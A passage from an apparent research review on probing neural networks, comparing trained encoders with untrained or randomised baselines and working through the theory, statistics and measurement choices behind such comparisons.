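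Reconstruction was also the weakest objective in that more training text didn't reliably help. With 63 million training sentences, part-of-speech accuracy in the second layer of the autoencoder without attention was 70.2%, compared with 90.5% in the untrained network. Zhang and Bowman see this as an example of the known tendency of plain autoencoders to learn to copy.

Conneau's probes had 100,000 labelled sentences per task, which probably favoured the untrained encoders. With 1,000 sentences, the same autoencoders might have shown a larger advantage over untrained encoders. A probe on an untrained SONAR encoder would therefore need the same number of examples as Nellessen's original probe.

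### BERT with every weight random

BERT, the masked-word model, shows a much larger gain over an untrained copy on Conneau's tasks. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, probed all 12 layers, using the vector of a special token at the start of the input. They also probed a copy whose weights were all random, including the word vectors. The table gives the trained scores for four layers, with the gain over the untrained copy in brackets.

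| Layer | Swapped words | Replaced word | Swapped clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3 (+0.3) | 49.9 (−0.1) | 53.9 (+3.9) |
| 5 | 81.4 (+31.4) | 60.2 (+10.3) | 64.1 (+14.1) |
| 9 | 87.0 (+37.1) | 63.4 (+13.4) | 78.7 (+28.9) |
| 12 | 86.4 (+36.4) | 65.2 (+15.3) | 74.9 (+25.4) |

The correctness probe scores within a point of 50 on every layer of the untrained copy, so nearly all of the correctness signal remains after subtracting this baseline. The untrained copy does encode sentence length, which a probe can read from the top layer with about 91% accuracy. Training lowers that to 69.5%.

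BERT's best score on replaced words is 65.2, 8 points below the 73.3 that Conneau and colleagues reported for a random LSTM. This gap is another reason to distrust the 73.3, because BERT was trained to predict hidden words and it would be very surprising if an untrained network were better at detecting a word that doesn't belong.

The 37 points on swapped words do not show what reconstruction training can do, because BERT's training objective is further from copying and BERT is much larger than Conneau's encoders. The baselines also differ, since Conneau's random encoders kept trained word vectors, unlike Jawahar's random BERT. On ordinary classification tasks such as sentiment, Wieting and Kiela found that replacing trained word vectors with random ones lowered random encoders' scores by an average of 5.4 points.

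Newer studies of language models have tried to separate the effect of the word vectors from that of the rest of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) kept a model's word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, much as Conneau and colleagues did. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tested whether probes could find who did what to whom in a sentence. When the word vectors could still change during the probe's training, pre-trained networks beat random ones by 12 to 19 points on F1, a measure that combines missed answers and false ones. With almost all of the word vectors frozen, the lead in the paper's Base and Medium models shrank to 3 or 4 points. A good part of an apparent gain from pre-training can therefore depend on the word vectors and on what the researcher allows to change.

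*Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (2024) uses a task closer to the correctness tasks. It studies BART, which turns structured facts into sentences and sometimes leaves out a fact. A probe has to predict these omissions from the encoder's vectors. Over five random versions of the encoder, its average balanced accuracy was 0.49, which is chance. As with BERT, subtracting the random baseline therefore leaves the trained encoder's full margin above chance. But it's less surprising here that only the trained model's vectors help to predict the omissions, because they are that model's own mistakes, whereas a sentence's grammaticality doesn't depend on the network.

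### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The text autoencoders above are old and small, but Conneau's tasks are still used. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) applied them to language models layer by layer. Recent comparisons of reconstruction-trained and untrained networks tend to come from other fields, where the labels are unrelated to correctness.

*A Masked Autoencoder Approach to Unsupervised Steel Surface Defect Recognition* (2026) trained a network to fill in hidden parts of images of steel and then clustered the images by their vectors. The clusters matched the real defect types with 91.3% accuracy, compared with 40.8% for the same encoder with random weights and 34.7% for raw pixels. Clustering uses no labels to form the groups, so a probe trained on thousands of labels might have recovered much more information from the random encoder, as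 Zhang and Bowman's did. The result is good evidence that training made the defect types the most prominent differences between vectors, which is a stronger property than being readable by a probe.

The gap is often smaller or absent with labelled probes. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compared networks pre-trained on recordings of electrical brain activity with randomly initialised versions of the same networks. The random version did at least as well for three of six models at classifying sleep stages and three of six at recognising emotions. But pre-training helped five of six models detect the brain's response to an event, improving scores by 0.03 to 0.07. Cutting the labels to 10% didn't generally increase the advantage of pre-training, so the effect that Zhang and Bowman found in LSTMs isn't universal.

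In the same evaluation, two random versions of one model differed by 0.03 on average and by up to 0.115 (0.857 against 0.741), so a single random network can be a misleading baseline. If Conneau's encoders varied as much, some of the smaller remainders in their tables could change sign with a different random initialisation.

Vision models trained without reconstruction also give mixed results. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) tested whether a probe still works when the style of the images changes. For CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, the correlation was 0.34 after training and 0.31 with random weights. ResNet-50, an image classifier, did better with random weights than after training.

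Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee vectors that are easier to probe. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) varied the design of masked image autoencoders and found that reconstruction error did not predict the accuracy of a linear probe. Adi and colleagues had earlier found a similar mismatch in text. Their largest autoencoder reconstructed sentences best, but probes recovered less about the words from its vectors than from those of a smaller one. They thought the decoder might have learned English well enough to rely less on the vector. If so, improving an autoencoder could weaken a correctness signal in its vectors even as its output became more correct.

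## Theory: why a probe can succeed on an untrained network

A probe could detect swapped words from one of Conneau's untrained LSTMs but not from Jawahar's untrained BERT. Random weights contain no knowledge of English, so whatever the probe found in the LSTM came from the sentence, the word vectors or the probe's own training. The mathematics of random networks explains how this can happen and gives some idea of which kinds of correctness a probe should be unable to detect until a network is trained.

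### Fitting labels that mean nothing

A linear probe with enough dimensions can fit meaningless labels. Cover's theorem counts how many. Take *p* points, each a list of *N* numbers, in general position, which means that any *N* or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2^*p* ways to split the points into two classes, and a flat boundary through the origin can produce

$$C(p,N)=2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

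of them. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credits the result to several earlier authors.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves it by adding the points one at a time. If a boundary that splits the old points correctly can also pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise the new point has only one possible side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so *C*(*p*, *N* − 1) of the labellings double, and

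$$C(p+1,N)=C(p,N)+C(p,N-1)$$

A probe's bias term *b* counts as one more dimension. For the four corners of a square, two coordinates and a bias make *N* = 3, and the formula gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The missing two put one pair of diagonally opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class.

A SONAR vector has 1,024 numbers, so *N* is 1,025:

| Training examples | Share of all labellings that a linear probe can fit |
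|---|---|
| Up to 1,025 | 100% |
| 1,900 | More than 99.9% |
| 2,050 | 50% |
| 2,200 | Less than 0.1% |

The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) gives the same threshold in another form. If randomly labelled points arrive one by one, a probe can fit, on average, twice as many points as there are dimensions before it fails.

Real vectors may span only some of the dimensions of the space they are in. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) show in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that the halfway point then depends on the number of dimensions the data span. Nellessen's sums all follow the template "The result of X + Y is Z", so their vectors may span fewer dimensions than the full space. If they spanned only 50, a probe could fit only half of all possible labellings of about 100 examples.

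None of this explains held-out accuracy. A probe can fit 1,000 coin tosses perfectly and will still score about 50% on the next 1,000. Cover also asked how firmly the training labels settle the class of a new point. In the form that Häberle and Bölcskei give, for random labels that the probe can fit and a large number of dimensions, the probability that a new point could go on either side is

$$P(\beta)=\begin{cases}1 & \beta\le 2\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{\beta-1} & \beta>2\end{cases}$$

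where β is the number of examples per dimension. With 10,250 examples, a probe on SONAR would still have no settled answer for about 11% of new points.

But Cover's count treats every labelling as equally likely, which isn't true of real labels. *Curse of dimensionality*, a post on the pattern-recognition blog 37steps, describes how its author used Cover's curves for 25 years to warn students against having more dimensions than examples, then stopped after seeing many classifiers do well under those conditions. Similar objects tend to belong to the same class and have similar vectors, so a boundary that fits some of them often works for others.

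A probe's ability to fit its training data therefore doesn't explain why untrained encoders beat chance on held-out sentences. It doesn't explain Nellessen's addition result either, since the probe scored 80% on the training set and 76% on the test set. A probe that could fit anything would have scored close to 100% on the training set.

### What a random projection keeps

To do well on new examples, a probe needs vectors that have kept something related to the label. Even a random linear map keeps a lot. A random projection multiplies the input by a table of random numbers, and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma says that this roughly preserves distances. With a suitably scaled projection *P* to *k* numbers, every pair of points *x* and *y* in a set of *p* will very probably satisfy

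$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\|x-y\|^2\le\|Px-Py\|^2\le(1+\varepsilon)\,\|x-y\|^2$$

if *k* is large enough. The required *k* grows only in proportion to ln(*p*)/ε², and the length of the original vectors doesn't matter. Ten thousand points form about 50 million pairs. A random projection to 1,024 numbers will probably keep all 50 million squared distances within 30% of their original values, and a typical one changes by only about 4%.

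The projection will preserve some of a wide gap between valid and invalid inputs, but it may close a narrow one. A projection to a longer vector loses no information. Wieting and Kiela projected word vectors of 300 numbers to 4,096, and for any linear probe on the short vectors, some linear probe on the long vectors gives identical answers.

A linear projection doesn't add anything, however. In *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features*, Amid, Anil and colleagues (2022) trained linear classifiers to sort small photographs by subject. Classifiers trained on a random linear projection of the pixels did about as well as those trained on the raw pixels, and giving the projection more dimensions didn't help.

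A probe can detect which tokens a text contains even when the word vectors are random, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In 1,024 dimensions, their typical overlap is 1/√1,024, or about 0.03. Suppose an encoder adds up the random vectors of ten tokens, each of length 1. Projecting the sum onto the vector for a closing bracket gives about 1 if the text contains one closing bracket, and typically a value within 0.1 of zero if it contains none.

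An untrained SONAR encoder would therefore probably preserve many of the surface cues in Nellessen's data, such as an unusually large answer or a telltale token in a broken function. This makes the untrained baseline more useful, because subtracting it also removes some of the effect of those cues.

### What random non-linear layers add

Non-linear layers can make a property readable that no linear probe could read from the input. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) uses the example of XOR, the labelling of a square that puts opposite corners in the same class. No straight line separates these classes, but one extra dimension is enough. Take a unit that computes *r* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1):

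| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *r* | *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is a linear function of *x*₁, *x*₂ and *r*, and a threshold of 0.5 separates the classes. Any unit works if the sum of its outputs at one pair of opposite corners differs from the sum at the other pair, and random units often meet this condition.

Some machine-learning methods rely on untrained networks producing useful features. Reservoir computing, for example, feeds a sequence into a fixed random recurrent network, called the reservoir, and trains only a linear readout of its states. An untrained LSTM with a linear probe is essentially a reservoir computer, and Zhang and Bowman describe their untrained baseline as part of that tradition.

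On ten standard sentence tasks, such as sentiment and paraphrase detection, Wieting and Kiela's best random encoders averaged only 1.7 points below InferSent, a trained encoder, and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which took about a month to train. Averaged word vectors scored 81.5% at classifying questions by type, compared with 88.8% for a random projection of the word vectors and 90.8% for InferSent. A linear projection followed by an average gives a linear probe no information that it couldn't get from the averaged vectors, so the seven-point gain probably came from the non-linear steps that Wieting and Kiela also tried, such as taking a maximum or replacing negative values with zero. All of these encoders started from trained word vectors, though.

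Amid and colleagues found a clearer effect in images. A linear classifier did better on features from random non-linear networks than on raw pixels, for every network design they tried, and its accuracy kept rising as they added features. But each feature came from a separately initialised network, so the classifier used 3,072 networks in the main comparison. The usual untrained baseline takes all its features from a single network, where they tend to be correlated, so it may be weaker.

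Wieting and Kiela cite Cover as the inspiration for their random encoders, because points are more likely to be linearly separable after a non-linear map to more dimensions. This separability is at best part of the reason for good held-out scores. In *What Makes Freezing Layers in Deep Neural Networks Effective?*, Coil and Cheney (2025) trained image classifiers with some layers frozen at their random initial values. At a width of 256 units, these networks scored lower than fully trained ones on the training images (85.2% against 88.2%) but slightly higher on the test images (46.3% against 45.6%). If the random layers helped mainly by making the data easier to separate, training accuracy should have risen. Coil and Cheney suspect that freezing works more like regularisation, which limits overfitting.

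### How word order gets into the vector

Some random encoders can't detect jumbled text at all. The simplest encoder averages the word vectors *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ. If a jumbled copy has the word *e*_π(*i*) at position *i*, then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_{\pi(i)}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i$$

because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. On a test set made up of sentences and their jumbled copies, any probe has to give both members of a pair the same answer, so it scores exactly 50%.

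Adding a vector *p*ᵢ for each position seems like an obvious remedy, but it changes nothing:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(e_{\pi(i)}+p_i\right)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

The right-hand side is the same for every order, so adding position vectors to random projections can't help when the results are combined by a plain average. Wieting and Kiela tried adding them and found that they didn't help.

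The average can reflect word order only if the network combines word and position in some other way before averaging. The next table uses single numbers instead of vectors, with dog = 1, bites = 0 and man = 3.

| Step | dog bites man | man bites dog |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 1, 0, 3 | 3, 0, 1 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Words plus positions 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 5 | 3, 1, 3 |
| Average | 2.33 | 2.33 |
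| max(0, value − 3) for each word | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0 |

The non-linear step separates the sentences because it treats "man" in third place differently from "man" in first place.

A recurrent network doesn't even need the non-linearity. In a simplified linear version, each new state is *h*ₜ = *A* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *B* *e*ₜ, with random matrices *A* and *B*. Starting from zero, the final state is

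$$h_n=\sum_{t=1}^{n}A^{\,n-t}B\,e_t$$

so the network multiplies each word by a matrix that depends on its distance from the end. With *A* = 0.5 and *B* = 1, "dog bites man" gives 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 3 = 3.25, while "man bites dog" gives 1.75.

The same formula shows how a recurrent network loses information about earlier words. With *A* = 0.5, a word ten steps back has about a thousandth of its original weight. An untrained LSTM has a similar problem, because the gate that controls how much memory it keeps starts out near 0.5. This may be why the untrained BiLSTM-last encoder scored at chance on swapped words, since a swap in the middle of a sentence has little effect on its final state. BiLSTM-max also uses the intermediate states, although the padding effect might have raised its score.

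A network can register word order without letting a probe detect bad grammar. In the linear recurrent network, each word adds a term to the probe's score that depends only on the word and its position. A probe could learn that "the" rarely ends a sentence, but not that "the of" is an odd pair, because that requires the network to combine neighbouring words non-linearly. Zhang and Bowman found that a probe can identify neighbouring words from an untrained LSTM's states, but 10,000 words can form 100 million ordered pairs, far too many for a probe to learn one by one.

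Trained word vectors make this much easier, because similar words have similar vectors. The 45 parts of speech in Zhang and Bowman's data form only 2,025 pairs. Conneau's random encoders had trained word vectors, which probably helped them score above chance at detecting swapped words.

SONAR's encoder is a transformer, whose tokens exchange information through attention, a weighted average over the other tokens. Initial weights are usually small, so attention starts out nearly uniform and the result is close to a plain average. This could explain why the untrained BERT scored 50%. An untrained SONAR might likewise score well below Nellessen's 93% on jumbled sentences. But random attention isn't perfectly uniform and a probe can use small differences, so the score would have to be measured.

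### Information and ease of reading

By the data-processing inequality, an encoder that gives every sentence its own vector holds exactly as much information about validity as the text, so training can change only how easily a probe reads that information. Pimentel and colleagues conclude from the inequality that probing for a property is in principle the same as learning the task, and that researchers should always use the best probe they can. But the trained and untrained encoders can score differently only if the probe or its labelled data is limited. With no limit on either, both encoders would reach the best possible score, and the remainder after subtracting one score from the other would be zero however much the network had learned.

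*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines information as what an agent with some prior beliefs can extract after seeing a limited number of examples. Ordinary mutual information is the most that anyone could extract with unlimited data. The Bayesian measure doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, so an encoder can increase it by making the property easier to learn. A vector can also leave the agent more uncertain about the property than before.

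Measuring how easily a probe can read information fits the evidence better than ordinary mutual information, which doesn't explain why Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM fell so far behind when the probe had fewer labelled examples. The drawback is that the remainder is then not a fixed property of a network. It needn't even shrink as the probe gets stronger, since Conneau's remainders were larger on average with the MLP than with the linear probe.

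### Which correctness tasks should defeat random features

Cover's count also limits what a linear probe can do with any fixed set of features. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) states it as an upper bound for points in any arrangement. For example, a rule that classes every string of 20 yes-or-no inputs as valid or invalid must label 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible rules. A linear probe on 1,024 fixed features can reproduce at most about 2 to the power of 11,711 of them without error. It therefore makes errors on nearly every rule, whether the features are random or trained.

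The bound doesn't identify which rules those are, and the rules of arithmetic and chess are hardly typical of the rest. The case for expecting random features to fail on them depends on what decides the label:

| Invalid example | What decides the label | Expected score with an untrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Code with a missing closing bracket | A count of tokens | High, even with a plain average |
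| "10 / 0" where the valid code has "0 / 10" | The order of two tokens | Above chance if the encoder registers order |
| A sum with a wrong answer | An exact relation among three numbers | Near chance without surface cues |
| An illegal chess move | The position after all earlier moves | Near chance without surface cues |

For sums, a linear probe learns nothing if there are equal numbers of valid and invalid examples and the two groups have the same average vector. The slope of the logistic-regression loss at *w* = 0 and *b* = 0 is then zero, because with equal numbers it is proportional to the difference between the two averages. Since the loss is convex, the probe can't do better than giving every input a probability of 50%.

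Suppose the encoder averages token vectors that each depend only on the token and its position. The two class averages are then equal if every token is equally common at every position in both classes. A researcher can ensure this by shuffling the answers among the correct sums to make the wrong ones. Nellessen instead used random numbers as wrong answers, so even with this simple encoder, the class averages might have differed enough for the probe to detect.

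A random network with non-linear layers mixes the three numbers in a sum, so a probe on it could in principle beat chance. But there are 10,201 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 100, and if each number is one token with a random vector, 68 is no closer to 69 than to 3. Learning that 23 + 45 = 68 therefore barely helps the probe with 23 + 46. The prediction of near-chance accuracy is weaker if the text is split into digits, because there are only 100 pairs of final digits, and a probe that learned to check the last digit of each answer would catch about 90% of shuffled answers.

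Chess legality should be harder still. Whether a knight can move to a square depends on where the knight stands and what occupies the square, and either may have been determined as early as the second move or as late as the thirtieth. Every new move also overwrites part of the earlier position. A reservoir is poorly suited to this task because Wieting and Kiela's echo state networks rely on the influence of old inputs fading. If the network keeps half of its memory at each move, the input from a knight's move 28 moves ago has less than a hundred-millionth of its original weight, although the knight's position affects legality as much as that of a piece that has just moved. If an untrained network still scored well on chess legality, the most likely reason would be a surface cue in the examples.

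## Measurement: which random network to subtract, and in what units

Conneau and colleagues put random encoders on top of trained word vectors, while Jawahar and colleagues randomised every weight in BERT. Both called the result untrained, but subtracting these two baselines measures different things. The units also matter, because the difference between two scores can look tiny in percentage points and large in bits.

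### Several ways to randomise a network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of random network in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They studied sparse autoencoders, not probes, but anyone running a probing study also has to choose which kind of random network to use. Their networks came from Pythia, a family of open language models, and had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

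| Version | Word vectors | Other weights | What a comparison with the trained model isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | Random | Random, as they were before training | Everything that training changed |
| Re-randomised with embeddings | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with the trained mean and variance | The arrangement of the weights, apart from their overall scale |
| Re-randomised without embeddings | Trained | Random, with the trained mean and variance | The arrangement of the weights above the word vectors |
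| Noise control | A new random vector each time a word occurs | Trained | Whether the method falls to chance when words have no stable identity |

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on each version, mostly using 100 million tokens of text and allowing 32 active units per token. They then sampled 100 units from each autoencoder. For each unit, a language model read the passages that activated it most strongly and described what they had in common. Using only this description, the model then judged whether the words marked in other passages activated the unit. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct marking ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5.

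In the largest model, the results for the trained network and the three random networks overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. The random networks did worse than the trained one in small models such as Pythia-70M, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. Heap and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds only for the 70M model, so small differences in the larger models may be due to the choice of seed.

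A unit in a random network can score well because it responds to a single word, which is easy to describe. One unit in layer 20 of a fully re-randomised model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". To detect this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens:

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v$$

where *p*ᵥ is the share of the unit's activity that falls on token *v*. A unit that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. The entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. In the random ones it tended to be lower, and the units did not become more complex in later layers.

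The noise control also had consistently high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction. But only the trained model had units that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Training had therefore changed the units in a way that didn't show up in the average interpretability score. Heap and colleagues say their results don't rule out that sparse autoencoders learn something extra from trained networks.

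On several measures, the re-randomised networks were closer to the trained network than the step-0 network was. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights and re-randomisation preserves the new size. In SONAR, larger weights could make a re-randomised encoder's attention less uniform than at initialisation, so its output might reflect more of the word order and score higher on jumbled sentences. The remainder would then be smaller even though SONAR hadn't changed, so a study should try both kinds of random network.

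### Randomising the sparse autoencoder instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language models alone and randomised parts of the autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder's encoder decides which units turn on, and its decoder holds a direction for each unit. The reconstruction is the sum of the active units' directions, each multiplied by the unit's activity. They tried three restrictions:

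- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random initial values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives their results for one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Each figure is an average over three seeds.

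| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Single-unit probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Single-unit probing picks the unit that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other examples and trains a probe on that unit alone. A probe that guesses scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing some units can make the model say that Paris is in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris.

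Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their partly random autoencoders match fully trained ones, but it would be fairer to say that they achieve most of the same performance. They cite scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, but the two baseline scores come from different restrictions, and no single restriction does that well on both tests. In their significance tests across two language models, fully trained autoencoders did better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

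The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned perpendicular component of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which limits the learned component to 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681.

Their test on artificial data is more convincing. They built vectors from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the structure behind the data.

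Anyone looking for a "jumbled sentence" unit in the SONAR autoencoders that Pochinkov and Darmawan released would need two checks. Training an autoencoder on vectors from an untrained SONAR encoder would test whether the unit depends on SONAR's training. Training a partly random autoencoder on the real SONAR vectors would test whether the unit depends on what the autoencoder learned. Some of the 131,072 units will probably track jumbled sentences by chance, so the researcher should also choose the unit on one set of sentences and test it on another.

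### Matching the baseline to the claim

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of brain regions they tested, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions. The paper argues that claims about the inside of a neural network are also statistical inferences, so researchers should test them against explicit alternatives and report their uncertainty.

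Its list of alternatives includes fully random networks, networks with one random block, partially trained networks, shuffled labels and random rotations of the vectors. These aren't interchangeable. A random rotation *Q*, for example, is useless as a baseline for a linear probe, because

$$(Qw)\cdot(Qh)=w\cdot h$$

so a rotated probe on the rotated vectors gives exactly the same answers. Rotation is more useful for testing a claim about individual coordinates, such as the single SONAR coordinate that tracks text length. A partially trained network, on the other hand, suits a claim about the later part of training. SONAR has a natural one in NLLB, the translation model that supplied its starting weights.

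### Percentage points and shares

Take the published swapped-word scores from Conneau's study at face value. Reconstruction training raised BiLSTM-max from 70.6% to 71.9% and the convolutional encoder from 62.0% to 71.9%. The remainders are 1.3 and 9.9 points, but neither figure shows how much signal there was to explain. With *T* for the trained score, *U* for the untrained score and *C* for chance, the share of the above-chance signal that remains is

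$$\frac{T-U}{T-C}$$

For BiLSTM-max this is 1.3/21.9, or about 6%. For the convolutional encoder it is 9.9/21.9, or about 45%.

Another option is to measure the share of probe errors on the untrained network that disappear with the trained one. The table compares the three measures by pairing SONAR's score of 93% on jumbled sentences with two invented scores for an untrained network.

| Untrained | Trained | Remainder in points | Share of above-chance signal | Share of errors removed |
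|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70.6 | 71.9 | 1.3 | 6% | 4% |
| 62.0 | 71.9 | 9.9 | 45% | 26% |
| 62.0 (invented) | 93 | 31.0 | 72% | 82% |
| 90.0 (invented) | 93 | 3.0 | 7% | 30% |

The last row shows how much the choice of measure can matter. If an untrained SONAR scored 90%, training would account for only 7% of the signal but would still remove nearly a third of the errors. The share of the signal is better for judging how surprising the original 93% was, and the share of errors is better for judging how much training helped on harder cases. The share of the signal is also unstable near chance. If the untrained network scored 51% and the trained one 52%, training would account for half of the signal, but a one-point difference could easily be noise. Studies should therefore report both raw scores, whichever measure they use.

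### Sampling error and random seeds

Conneau's test sets have 10,000 sentences. If the two tests are independent, the standard error of the difference between scores *p*₁ and *p*₂ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.202+0.208}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.0064$$

or 0.64 points. The 1.3-point remainder is about twice that, so its 95% interval runs from just above 0 to about 2.6 points, or up to about 12% of the above-chance signal. The convolutional encoder's 9.9 points are about 15 standard errors from zero.

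In practice the tests aren't independent, because both probes classify the same sentences. Let *d* be the share of sentences that exactly one of the probes gets right, and Δ the difference in accuracy. The standard error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}$$

If the probes disagree this way on 41% of the sentences, as expected if their errors were independent, the standard error is again 0.64 points. If they disagree on only 10%, it falls to 0.32 points, and the 1.3-point remainder is quite convincing. A table of accuracies doesn't give *d*, so a study should also count the disagreements.

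These calculations treat both networks as fixed, but another random initialisation would change the untrained score, and another training run would change the trained one. If each score varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error grows to √(0.64² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.6 points, and the 1.3-point difference is no longer distinguishable from zero. A standard deviation of 1 point is not pessimistic, since two random versions of one EEG model differed by 3 points on average. Averaging over 20 untrained encoders would almost eliminate the variation from initialisation, but not the variation between training runs.

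The probe also has a random seed, and changing it can reverse the ranking of two layers. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, probed ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, for parts of speech. With one probe seed, the first layer scored 97.48% and the second 97.31%. With another, the first scored 97.38% and the second 97.48%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a simple way to handle the variation between untrained networks. Run the whole analysis on *B* random networks, count how many score at least as high as the trained one, and compute

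$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained network's score, the *p*-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If two match it, the *p*-value is 3/21, or about 0.14.

The paper tried this with 100 random networks on three tasks. Probes identified the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from every layer of BERT, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. The sentiment test used only 1,000 sentences, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, so the result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

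In the remaining task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the vectors of Pythia-160M. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers on top of them lowered this to about 38% by the last layer. Trained layers did modestly better than random ones, but in the final layers the difference was about 25 times the spread between random networks. A highly significant difference can therefore be modest in size, so a study needs to report both significance and size.

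### Selectivity

A high score may also come from the probe's own ability to memorise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes measuring this with selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might be a verb in every sentence. These tags follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe has to memorise them word by word.

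Voita and Titov repeated the experiment on ELMo with a large non-linear probe:

| Layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | −2.6 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 5.6 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 7.9 |

The figure is negative because a large probe finds random tags easier to predict from word vectors than real ones. Each vector identifies its word exactly, so the probe can memorise a random tag for each word, but the real tags of many words change with the context. The vectors may still contain information about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than larger ones at similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, which is a good reason to prefer them.

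Control accuracy fell by about 7 points between the word vectors and the second layer, although the probe stayed the same. It clearly depends on the vectors too, when it is supposed to depend only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a related problem with a method that prompts a language model to act as the probe. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, and by this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other tests suggested otherwise, so it questioned the assumption that random labels isolate the probe's contribution.

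Selectivity also can't replace an untrained baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. But the representation may encode the property without the network having learned it. For example, a linear probe can be just as selective on word vectors randomly projected to a higher dimension as on the original vectors.

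The word-by-word design doesn't carry over directly to a correctness signal. Test sentences usually don't appear in the training set, so if each sentence gets its own random label, memorising the training labels doesn't help the probe on the test set. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled the labels across whole sequences. On parity (whether a count is odd or even), the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored almost 100%. In such a case, selectivity is little more than accuracy minus chance.

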